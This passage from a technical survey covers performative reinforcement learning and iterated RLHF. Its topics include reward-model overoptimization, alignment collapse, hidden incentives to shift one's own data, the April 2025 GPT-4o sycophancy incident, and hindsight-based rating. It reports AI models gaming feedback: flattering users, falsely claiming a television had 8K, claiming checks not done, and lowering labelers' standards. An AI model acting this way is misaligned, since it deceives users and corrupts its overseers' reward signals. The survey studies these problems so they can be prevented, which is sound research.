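Exploration does harm here, though it helped in the planning example. A learner that has only taken one box never finds out that taking both would give a higher reward, so it may keep getting 10. Bell and colleagues capture this with a weaker condition, which requires only that the actions a policy actually takes are equally good, so every deterministic policy meets it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable, but a designer who wants the reward of 10 has no reason to require ratifiability.

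### Learners that never settle

In another puzzle, Death in Damascus, a person must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has predicted the person's policy and is waiting in the city the person is more likely to choose. In Bell and colleagues' version, choosing a city earns 10 times the policy's probability of choosing the other one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and earns 5.

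Some learners cannot converge to an even mix between the cities. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except for occasional random tries that become rarer over time. At nearly every step it strongly favors one city, so it never mixes evenly and never converges. It also earns almost no reward, because Death is nearly always in the city it chooses. A judge that gave lower scores to whatever the learner currently did most often would create the same problem.

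A softmax learner can mix actions because it gives each one some probability, with more for those with higher estimated values. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the probabilities depend on those estimates. Bell and colleagues simulated such learners in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The only ratifiable policy in this version, which is again the best, is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time. They lowered the temperature as n^(−α), where n is the number of steps so far, and ran at least 20,000 trials for each value of α. A run counted as a success if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 steps, since always going there is worth only 5. Learners converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough, and the success rate had a distinct kink at α = 0.5.

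Slow cooling isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a counterexample, the Repellor Problem, in which three actions form a cycle. The reward for each action is the probability of choosing the next one in the cycle, plus a bonus proportional to the action's own probability. The bonus applies only when all three probabilities are at least 1/4, and it is largest when they are near 1/3. Choosing all three with equal probability is the only ratifiable policy and also earns the most, about 2.03.

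Suppose the probabilities drift to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The actions then earn about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92, so the learner shifts toward the action it already favors. This continues until the bonus is gone, after which a policy earns at most 1/3 on average. Bell and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero never converges in this problem, provided it keeps trying every action. They suspect that learners also fail to converge in a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. Their simulated learners kept cycling between the moves, and the cycles grew longer for ε-greedy learners.

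### Retraining when the effects of actions change

These failures involve a single decision, but in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) studied repeated retraining for agents that act over many steps. Deploying a policy π creates an environment M(π) with its own rewards and transition probabilities (the chances of reaching each next state after an action). The learner finds the best policy for M(π) as if that environment would stay fixed, deploys the policy, and faces a new environment. As with forecasts, a performatively stable policy is best in the environment it creates, while a performatively optimal one earns the most when each policy is judged in the environment it creates.

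Later rewards count for less in this theory. Each step multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor δ, so the weights add up to the horizon, n = 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps, and the weighted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is at most 10.

Changing transitions make the proof harder. Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a table of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is a weighted sum of the table's entries. The transition probabilities determine which tables are possible, so the set of options changes after each deployment, whereas a forecaster always chooses from the same set of models. To handle this, Mandal and colleagues use an equivalent problem whose options stay fixed. They also subtract a penalty from the objective, λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries, to give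 it the curvature that convergence needs.

Let S be the number of states, and let ε_r and ε_p limit how far rewards and transitions move when the occupancy measure changes by one unit. Retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalized objective if

λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) × n⁴.

This condition is severe. With 64 states, a horizon of 10 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must be almost 200 million. The penalty then far outweighs the return, which is at most 10, and the stable policy does little except spread its visits evenly. A separate theorem shows that, for a suitable choice of λ, retraining reaches a policy whose return approaches the performatively optimal policy's return as the sensitivities approach zero. For moderate sensitivities, the theorem allows a large shortfall.

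In practice, retraining settles with a much smaller λ than the theorem requires. Mandal and colleagues tested it on a small grid where one agent steered toward a goal and others could override its moves by accepting a penalty. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the others responded smoothly to changes in the first agent's policy, and failed to settle when they responded almost abruptly. With a smoother response, it settled only when λ was large enough.

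When the learner has to estimate the new environment from its own attempts, the proof also needs a coverage assumption. The deployed policy must visit every state and action that the best policy for the new environment uses, and must not visit them far less often than that policy does. The learner that has given up planning violates this assumption because it never visits the states where it could check.

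When the judge is a reward model, retraining it changes the rewards but usually not the transitions, since adding a word to a text produces the same longer text whichever judge is in use. The larger term therefore drops out of the condition, but λ must still exceed a million in the example. Transitions do change if users or websites start treating the learner differently.

The number of states is a further obstacle, because every possible beginning of a transcript is a state. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal, 2024) replaces the number of states in the bound with the number of features that describe them, so there can be infinitely many states. But rewards and transitions must then be linear in those features, and nobody has shown this for transcripts. The theory also assumes that the environment reacts fully and immediately to each new policy.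 *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment depend on its own past as well as on the latest policy, which better describes a reward model that developers update from its previous version.

### Two kinds of stable mixture

For forecasts with convex losses, Farina and Perdomo avoided making any assumptions about how the world reacts by letting the learner deploy a mixture. Mandal (2026) asks whether mixtures can do the same for agents. The learner draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each attempt, and the environment responds to that policy.

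The global gap of a mixture is the most that any single fixed policy would have gained over it, on average, in the environments that the mixture's policies create. A mixture is globally stable if this gap is zero. For example, suppose a learner in Damascus alternates each day between committing to one city and committing to the other. It earns 0, because Death knows each day's policy. Always staying in Damascus would have earned 5 on average in those same environments, so the mixture isn't globally stable.

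By the performance difference lemma, the global gap is the sum of the rival's advantages in each state, weighted by how often the *rival* would visit that state. The local gap uses the same formula but weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it. It shows whether the learner could gain by acting differently in states it already visits. For a single policy, a local gap of zero means that no small change would raise its return in its current environment, so gradient training that treats the environment as fixed leaves the policy unchanged.

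Mandal separates the two with an example, the survival chain. An agent must get through H stages, choosing action 1 or action 2 at each, and earns a reward only if it survives them all. In environment A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 is fatal with probability 2ε. In environment B, the risks are reversed. The agent always faces the environment in which its deployed policy is less likely to survive.

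In a two-stage example with ε = 1/2, the wrong action is always fatal. The learner deploys policies that choose almost evenly, half of them leaning slightly toward action 1 and half toward action 2. Environments B and A then appear equally often. At each stage the two actions are equally good on average, so the local gap is almost zero. The learner survives about one attempt in four.

A rival policy that always takes action 1 dies immediately in environment B but always survives in environment A, so it survives half the time and reaches the second stage only in A. The deployed policies reach that stage equally often in both environments, so averages over their visits do not show the advantage of taking action 1 twice.

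No other mixture avoids this. Any policy the learner deploys survives with the lower of its probabilities in A and B, which is at most (1 − ε)^H. A policy that chooses action 1 or action 2 with a single coin flip and then repeats it at every stage survives with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)^H)/2 in either environment. At least one of the two fixed policies must therefore beat the learner's policy by at least the difference between these two values. With ten stages and a 20% risk from each wrong action, the coin-flip policy survives 55% of the time and the learner's at most 35%.

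Mixtures were enough for forecasts because some learners have vanishing regret however the data react. The same holds for agents if only the rewards change, because the return is then a weighted sum over occupancy measures and the set of possible measures stays fixed. If the transitions change too, so does that set. The chance of surviving the chain is the product of the chances at each stage, and a policy that randomizes separately at every stage cannot reproduce a single coin flip at the start. With only one stage, the return is linear in the policy and the two gaps are equal.

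### How small the gap can get

The local gap can always be driven toward zero, even if the environment changes abruptly with the policy. Mandal's algorithm is a version of Hedge, a standard no-regret method that multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its value. Here the factor also grows with how often the deployed policy visits the state. With A actions, an even mixture of the policies from T rounds has a local gap of at most

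n² × √(S ln A / 2T).

With 64 states, four actions and a horizon of 10, this bound is about 0.67 after a million deployments, and returns range from 0 to 10.

Global stability needs an assumption, which Mandal calls bounded transition range. There must be some fixed set of transition probabilities from which no policy moves the environment by more than ε_P. (The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the chances of each next state.) Within that range the transitions may jump, and the rewards may change in any way at all. Hedge without the weighting by visits then has a global gap of at most

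n² × √(ln A / 2T) + δ × ε_P × n³.

The last term does not shrink with more rounds. At a horizon of 10 and an ε_P of only 0.01, it equals 9, so the result guarantees almost nothing.

Part of this floor is unavoidable, but it isn't clear how much. Mandal proves that a learner restricted to its own trajectories can be left with a gap of at least δ × ε_P × n/8, or about 0.011 in the same example. The proof uses K actions, all but one of which succeed half the time. The remaining action does slightly better than that when the learner chooses it less than half the time, and slightly worse otherwise. A learner with too few attempts can't tell which action this is.

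The bound applies only if the learner has at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories, about 8,300 for 20 actions. The example contains a single decision, so a no-regret learner with unlimited data could still bring the gap to zero. In the survival chain, the gap stays above a floor however much data the learner has, but this floor grows with the square of ε_P, so it is much smaller when ε_P is small.

When the policy affects only the rewards, ε_P is zero and the floor disappears. A learner facing a retrained reward model can then, in principle, reach global stability with a mixture, however abruptly the reward model changes. But the algorithm needs values for every action in every state, which is impossible for transcripts. The environment must also respond to the policy drawn for each attempt, so developers would need a separate reward model for each policy in the mixture. A single reward model trained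 on all the pooled answers responds to the mixture as a whole, and Mandal does not cover this case.

The gap can return when the judge takes part in the attempt. Mandal also turns the survival chain into a game with fixed rules, in which a second player chooses which action is safe. Some mixtures in that game are locally stable but have a large global gap. A learning critic that intervened halfway through a task could put the learner in a similar position.

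### Algorithms that aim at the best policy

Even a globally stable mixture can be bad. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is stable in every sense above but earns half the achievable reward. A learner can do better only if it accounts for how its policy changes its rewards.

Let x be the learner's probability of taking one box and y the probability to which the predictor responds. The average reward is

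5 + 10y − 5x.

The predictor's response y always equals x, so raising x increases the reward by 5 per unit. A learner that treats y as fixed calculates instead that raising x reduces the reward by 5 per unit. Ordinary policy-gradient training, which adjusts action probabilities directly and is common for language models, leads to the same error.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the full slope by experiment. Their algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and measures each version's return in the environment that version creates. In Newcomb's problem, a learner could try x = 0.6 and x = 0.4, earn 8 and 7, and conclude that the slope is 5. The algorithm averages many such comparisons and steps toward the policy that looks best.

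Chen and Huang prove that the method reaches the performatively optimal policy, to within any chosen error, under several assumptions. Rewards and transitions must change smoothly with the policy, so they cannot jump at a threshold. Every policy must also visit every state with at least some minimum frequency, which fails in the planning example and cannot realistically hold when the states are transcripts. The number of policies to evaluate grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many.

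The objective must also include a bonus for randomness, with a weight λ large enough to outweigh the environment's reaction. Otherwise, the algorithm might stop at a policy that no small change improves but that is far from the best. The bonus also changes which policy is optimal. For Newcomb's problem, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the formula gives a λ of about 3.8. The optimal policy then takes one box only 52% of the time and earns 7.6. A much smaller λ would work in this easy case, but the theorem gives no way to recognize such cases in general.

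*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead adds terms to the usual gradient to account for how the rewards and transitions shift with the policy. The learner has to know these shifts, which follow a specific formula in the main analysis. The paper describes its result as convergence to performatively optimal policies, but the theorem leaves an error proportional to n. The difference between the best and worst possible returns is also proportional to n, so the theorem guarantees little about how good the final policy is.

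Basu and colleagues also ran their method on a grid like the one Mandal and colleagues used. After 1,000 rounds it reached a return of about 18, compared with about 5 for a retraining method that reuses old data and almost 0 for plain retraining, though plain retraining had by far the most stable policy. These returns are hard to interpret because all the rewards they describe for this grid are penalties, which can't add up to a positive return.

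A learner can also evaluate whole policies rather than single actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across a set of possible environments. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem. So far the method handles only problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes.

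To use Chen and Huang's method with a retrained reward model, developers would have to retrain that model thousands of times, once for each small change to the policy. The method would also favor any change that led the next reward model to give higher rewards. In the example of the judge who trusts learners that usually check their work, the method would train the learner to check. But if claiming to have checked without doing so earned the same trust with less effort, the learner would be trained to do that instead.

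## Experiments with learners that change the data behind their own reward

RLHF has three steps: developers collect a labeler's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and train the policy against the reward model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it usually predicts that the labeler will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

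A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning. In the third step, developers usually use a policy-gradient method called PPO. They also penalize drift by subtracting a term from each answer's score. This term is κ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began. The average of that logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, measured in nats.

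If the policy drifts too far, its scores keep rising while the real quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimization. A common response is iterated RLHF, which repeats all three steps with the latest policy's answers.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues ran this loop for four rounds on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the labelers, so its scores were also the measure of true quality. In each round the researchers collected labels for 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds and tested the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

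In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had drifted about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round still had positive true scores at that distance, and the reward model's average scores had moved much closer to the true ones. Improvement slowed after the third round. Some overoptimization remained in every setup. The averages understated it, because the distributions of the two sets of scores still diverged as the policy drifted far from its start.

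The researchers compared training each new reward model on only the latest round's labels, on the pooled labels from all rounds, and on a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's worth. Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling was only slightly better than using the latest labels, and the latest-only setup had four seeds while the others had eight. By the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the others, so pooling probably helped mainly by supplying more labels. In the proofs about accumulated data, old data help instead by damping the learner's swings from one round to the next. There was little swing to damp in these experiments, because even the latest-only runs improved over the rounds.

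The policy's starting point in each round mattered more. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When the policy instead continued from the previous round's final weights, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted improved steadily with the same sampled labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to lost randomness, because after so much training the policy produced too little variety to keep improving. The learner that stopped planning before it had learned to check was stuck for a similar reason. Starting partway between the previous round's first and last weights gave steady gains on average, but the runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

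These results are encouraging about retraining, but four rounds are too few to show that the process settles, and nobody checked whether another round would produce the same reward model. The stand-in for the labelers also never changed, so the policy could influence which answers received labels but not how the stand-in judged them.

### Small changes in reward, large changes in policy

Wolf and colleagues point out that their loop is a case of performative prediction. The reward model is the deployed model, and the policy that trains against it produces the next data. A reward model is performatively stable if another round would leave it unchanged. The comparison fits best when the policy restarts each round, because its answers then depend only on the latest reward model and chance. A policy that continues from the previous round also carries the effects of every earlier reward model.

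The convergence theorem applies only if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues argue that this condition generally fails here, because a slightly different reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives a mathematical reason for such jumps. If each reward changes by at most ε, the value of the best policy changes by at most nε, where n is the horizon, but a different policy may become the best. Xu proves that when two actions tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make either one the sole best action. A policy that always chose the other must then switch completely to remain optimal, and one that divided its choices evenly among m tied actions must move (m − 1)/m of its probability. Ties and near-ties are common in language, where many wordings are equally good.

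A bonus for randomness removes the jump. Xu proves that, with a bonus of weight α, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most n/(2α) times the largest change in reward. The KL penalty has the same effect if each whole answer counts as one action, since it amounts to a bonus for randomness plus a fixed adjustment to the scores. But when the penalty's weight, κ, is small, a slight difference in scores can still greatly change the odds. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.001, the policy that maximizes the penalized score makes the better one exp(0.001/κ) times as likely as the other. Wolf and colleagues set κ to 0.0001, which gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If retraining reverses the difference in scores, the odds reverse as well.

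So the penalty makes the best policy depend smoothly on the reward model in principle, but the dependence is far too steep for the theorem to be useful. Actual policies move less than this because 6,000 training steps don't reach the exact maximum. A much larger κ would give real stability, but it would also keep the policy close to the model it started from.

### How a policy steers its reward model

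Wolf and colleagues trained the policy in each round as if its reward model would never change. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) work out what this assumption omits.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the average score that reward model φ gives to the answers of policy θ, minus the KL penalty. L(θ, φ) is the reward model's average error on those answers, and φ\*(θ) is the reward model that minimizes it. After the reward model has caught up with the policy, the policy's objective is

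F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ)).

Changing θ affects F directly and also through the reward model, so by the chain rule

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ × dφ\*/dθ.

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the steering term, which counts how the policy's answers change its future reward model. To find dφ\*/dθ, start from the fact that ∂L/∂φ is zero at φ\*(θ) for every θ. Differentiating that condition gives

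∂²L/∂φ∂θ + ∂²L/∂φ² × dφ\*/dθ = 0,

and therefore

dφ\*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ.

The reward model changes more when the new answers produce a larger gradient in its loss, and less when that loss is more sharply curved. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a steering term of +10 that outweighs the ordinary gradient of −5.

The steering term can supply the entire slope of true quality. Suppose a policy writes careful answers, of quality 3, with probability p, and otherwise writes padded answers, of quality 1. The reward model is too crude to tell them apart, so it gives every answer the same score. After retraining on truthful labels, that score is the average quality, 1 + 2p. If the reward model is held fixed, changing p doesn't change the score, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The steering term is 2, because raising p raises the score that the next reward model gives every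 answer.

The example generalizes to any reward model that includes an adjustable constant and is fit to truthful quality ratings by least squares, with no penalty on that constant. Such a model's errors on its training data average zero. Those data are the policy's answers, so the average score equals the average true quality, and F equals average true quality minus the KL penalty. A learner that followed the full gradient would optimize the objective its designers wanted. The usual form of RLHF fits the reward model to pairwise comparisons, which don't determine the constant, so this equality does not carry over exactly.

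### Alignment collapse and a proposed correction

Training that omits the steering term can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining corrects those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated answers. They also say that the feedback reinforces the errors the policy exploits. Truthful labels on an overrated answer should lower its score, so this is plausible mainly when the reward model is too simple to fit all the answers at once and fixes one error by making another.

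Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximate steering term to the score. For a single answer with score r and true quality U, the simplest version of the corrected score is

r − c × G × (r − U).

G measures how far a training step on this answer would move the answer's score, and c sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the score of overrated answers and raises the score of underrated ones.

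In the first test, an "answer" was a list of 50 numbers. Only three affected quality, which peaked when each of them was 2. The reward model was linear, so it could not represent a peak. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary policy gained reward by changing the irrelevant numbers while true quality fell. The corrected policy ended close to the peak, but the correction uses true quality, U, which the ordinary policy has no access to. At the peak, c × G is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so apart from a small penalty for large numbers, the corrected policy was maximizing 1.2U − 0.2r. It was learning almost directly from true quality, so its success is weak evidence that foresight helped.

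A second test used a small neural network as the reward model, with two layers of 32 units, and retrained it on only the 50 most recent answers. The ordinary policy approached the best answer and then drifted away. Gauthier and colleagues then changed the reward model without changing how the policy was trained. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, as did keeping every past answer, but enlarging the memory from 1 to 500 answers did not reliably help. This matches Wolf and colleagues' result for pooled labels and suggests that developers can avoid much of the problem without a steering term.

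The derivation of the steering term, like the convergence theorem, assumes a strongly convex loss. The neural network's loss in the same test did not meet this assumption. Gauthier and colleagues measured its curvature at 81 points, and at every point it was negative in at least one direction.

In the language-model experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for 500 steps. At each step it wrote eight short answers to one instruction and learned to imitate the highest-scoring answer. The reward model was a separate network in which only the last layer could change. Because true quality is unknown in practice, the researchers also tested a "lookahead" correction, which estimates the error from how the reward model's preferences changed at its last update. For example, if an answer's lead over a reference answer has just fallen, the correction treats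 the answer as overrated. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true labels vs. ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction vs. ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
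| Correction with true labels vs. lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first correction has a clear advantage, but it again used the labeler's judgment to choose among the eight answers, so lookahead is the fairer test. Lookahead's p-value is 0.029 on the researchers' one-sided test and would be about 0.057 on a two-sided test. Each method had only one training run, so these figures reflect variation between questions but not between runs. The labeler was a frozen copy of the starting model that scored each answer by the probability it assigned to that answer. "True quality" therefore meant closeness to what the original model would have written, which may well protect truthfulness on TruthfulQA but is a poor substitute for human judgment.

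### Removing the incentive instead

Six years earlier, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, treated a learner's influence on its own data as something to suppress. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behavior. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can increase its reward by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. Krueger and colleagues don't regard all such shifts as bad. A good collision warning is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts, and doing so changes its own data.

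Two small tests check whether a learner will exploit its influence on its own data. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if its prediction for one particular number exceeds 0.5, the other number becomes certain at the next step. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now in return for a smaller one later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

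| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the present step, but constant defection earns −1/2 per step, while constant cooperation earns 0. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the present reward, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperating would mean that it was giving up present reward to improve its own future inputs.

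Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Failures became common when the researchers added population-based training, a form of meta-learning (learning how to learn) that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward. But a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, so it tends to have more reward at the time of selection, and its copies spread. Large populations and frequent selection made failure more likely.

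Q-learning, a value-based method, could fail even without a population, and it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came after it had already cooperated, which made cooperating look about as good as defecting. These runs began with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first step that followed cooperation. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

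The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any later reward from its actions goes to another learner. This reduced failures in both tests almost to the level of ordinary learners, although populations of ten with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news service, where showing an article raised users' interest in similar ones, population-based training improved accuracy sooner but also changed the audience and its interests sooner. Swapping did little to reduce this change. Users in different copies came to want different things, so a learner could no longer move between copies without relearning.

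### What the steering term rewards when labelers change

Gauthier and colleagues want the learner to account for its influence, whereas Krueger and colleagues want to hide that influence from it. These recommendations conflict only if the influence changes the standard by which the learner is judged. In Gauthier and colleagues' 2026 analysis, the policy changes which answers receive labels, but each label still reports the true quality of its answer. The learner therefore gains by improving the information that its reward model receives. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service has no fixed true quality, because the clicks that the recommender predicts depend on interests it has helped to form. Krueger and colleagues note that learning from human feedback raises the same problem, since a learner could score better by changing people's preferences.

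The earlier example of careful and padded answers shows the difference if the reward model can now tell the two apart. Labelers still give careful answers a 3. Padded answers have a true quality of 1, but labelers get used to them and give them 1 + 4(1 − p), which rises the more often they see them.

| Share of careful answers, p | Label for padded answers | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Full gradient |
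|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4 | +1.6 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −3.6 |

A positive gradient leads toward careful answers. A learner that starts at p = 0.6 and follows the ordinary gradient ends up writing only careful answers, with a label and true quality of 3. If it follows the full gradient from the same point, it ends up writing only padded answers, with a label of 5 and a true quality of 1, because the steering term now rewards it for lowering the labelers' standards. Ordinary training also leads to padding from starting points below 0.5, but the full gradient does so from any starting point below 0.75.

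The corrections that Gauthier and colleagues tested would behave differently from the full gradient here. The version that uses true labels compares each score with the current label and leaves out any effect on future labelers. The lookahead version is riskier because it gives a bonus to answers whose reward-model scores have just risen. The bonus is sensible if the rise corrects an earlier underestimate, but it speeds up the drift if scores rose because labelers are coming to like padding.

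Between updates of the reward model, standard RLHF ignores the policy's influence on future labels. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that adding a second layer of selection can remove this protection. A company adds such a layer when it repeatedly keeps whichever candidate model its users rate highest, though it compares far fewer candidates than the experiments where failures were common.

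### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

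OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had found its behavior slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update on April 28. In an earlier statement, reproduced in a post on its community forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

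The incident shows that a reward signal and the test meant to catch its faults can share a bias. Both relied on users' immediate reactions, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on both. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

The incident is also not evidence of alignment collapse or of a shift in users' standards. OpenAI's account does not describe a reward model that learned from the sycophantic version's answers over several rounds, and a constant preference for agreement among people who click the thumbs would be enough to explain what happened. Retraining on fresh ratings would not remove this bias, because the new ratings would contain it too. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to reverse the update, so the fault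 may have been more in what the thumbs and the test metrics recorded than in what users thought.

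## Experiments on judging before or after the outcome is known

A user's thumbs-up at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast, because the user hasn't yet found out how well the advice works. Researchers disagree about whether a judge whose ratings feed into training should wait for the outcome. Some argue for waiting, because a learner can otherwise raise its score by making judges too optimistic. Others argue that approval must not depend on outcomes, because if it did, a learner could raise its score by arranging outcomes that only look good.

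Suppose a judge knows everything the learner knows and forecasts correctly. By the law of total expectation, the score this judge gives an action beforehand equals the average of the scores it would give after seeing each possible outcome, so waiting would only add luck to the individual scores. The dispute is therefore about imperfect judges, and whether the learner can more easily corrupt the judge's forecast or the record of what happened.

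### Advice that changes its own rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the case for waiting. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In their model, an assistant talks with a user, who then acts alone. Write s for the state of the world, such as the features of the televisions on sale, and z for the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the user acts on z. Then

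foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from the user's beliefs,

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from a world model.

The world model predicts outcomes without seeing the conversation. The assistant's words affect both values through z, because they influence what the user does. In the foresight value, they also influence which states the user believes in, so a false claim can raise the value without improving any outcome. In the hindsight value, they matter only through the user's choices. A poor world model will make mistakes, but the assistant's words can't influence those mistakes, so it gains nothing from misleading the user.

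In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A had it for $1,860 and option C for $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't specify a resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. B looks like the best deal to anyone who believes that claim, but the purchase has failed if B turns out not to have 8K. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

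The argument assumes that the assistant affects the world only through the user's choices. An agent that edits files or moves objects can change the outcome directly, and may also change how others record it. The judge in RLHS also reads the conversation before giving a rating, so flattery can still have some effect.

The judge must also wait long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the judge sees N steps of the aftermath, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

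δ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − δ),

where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty. The proof takes for granted that the judge sees outcomes as they really were.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of advice: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Every case had three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see all the features, while the user had to ask about them. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 of these choices for training and 1,000 for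 validation.

True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1. In the television example, C scores 1 and A scores 0.77. Under "partial hindsight", the judge learned only limited facts about the outcome, such as whether the purchased item met the requirement.

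The table shows results for Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trained on new answers throughout, while direct preference optimization (DPO) learned from a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model.

| Training method | What the judge knew | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
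| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction was almost perfect, but average utility was −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The gap between satisfaction and utility was wider with PPO than with DPO, as one would expect if the assistant was learning to exploit the judge. Hindsight made average utility positive, even when the weak assistant model simulated the outcomes, but 0.18 is still not much better than buying nothing. In restaurant and course advice, too, immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

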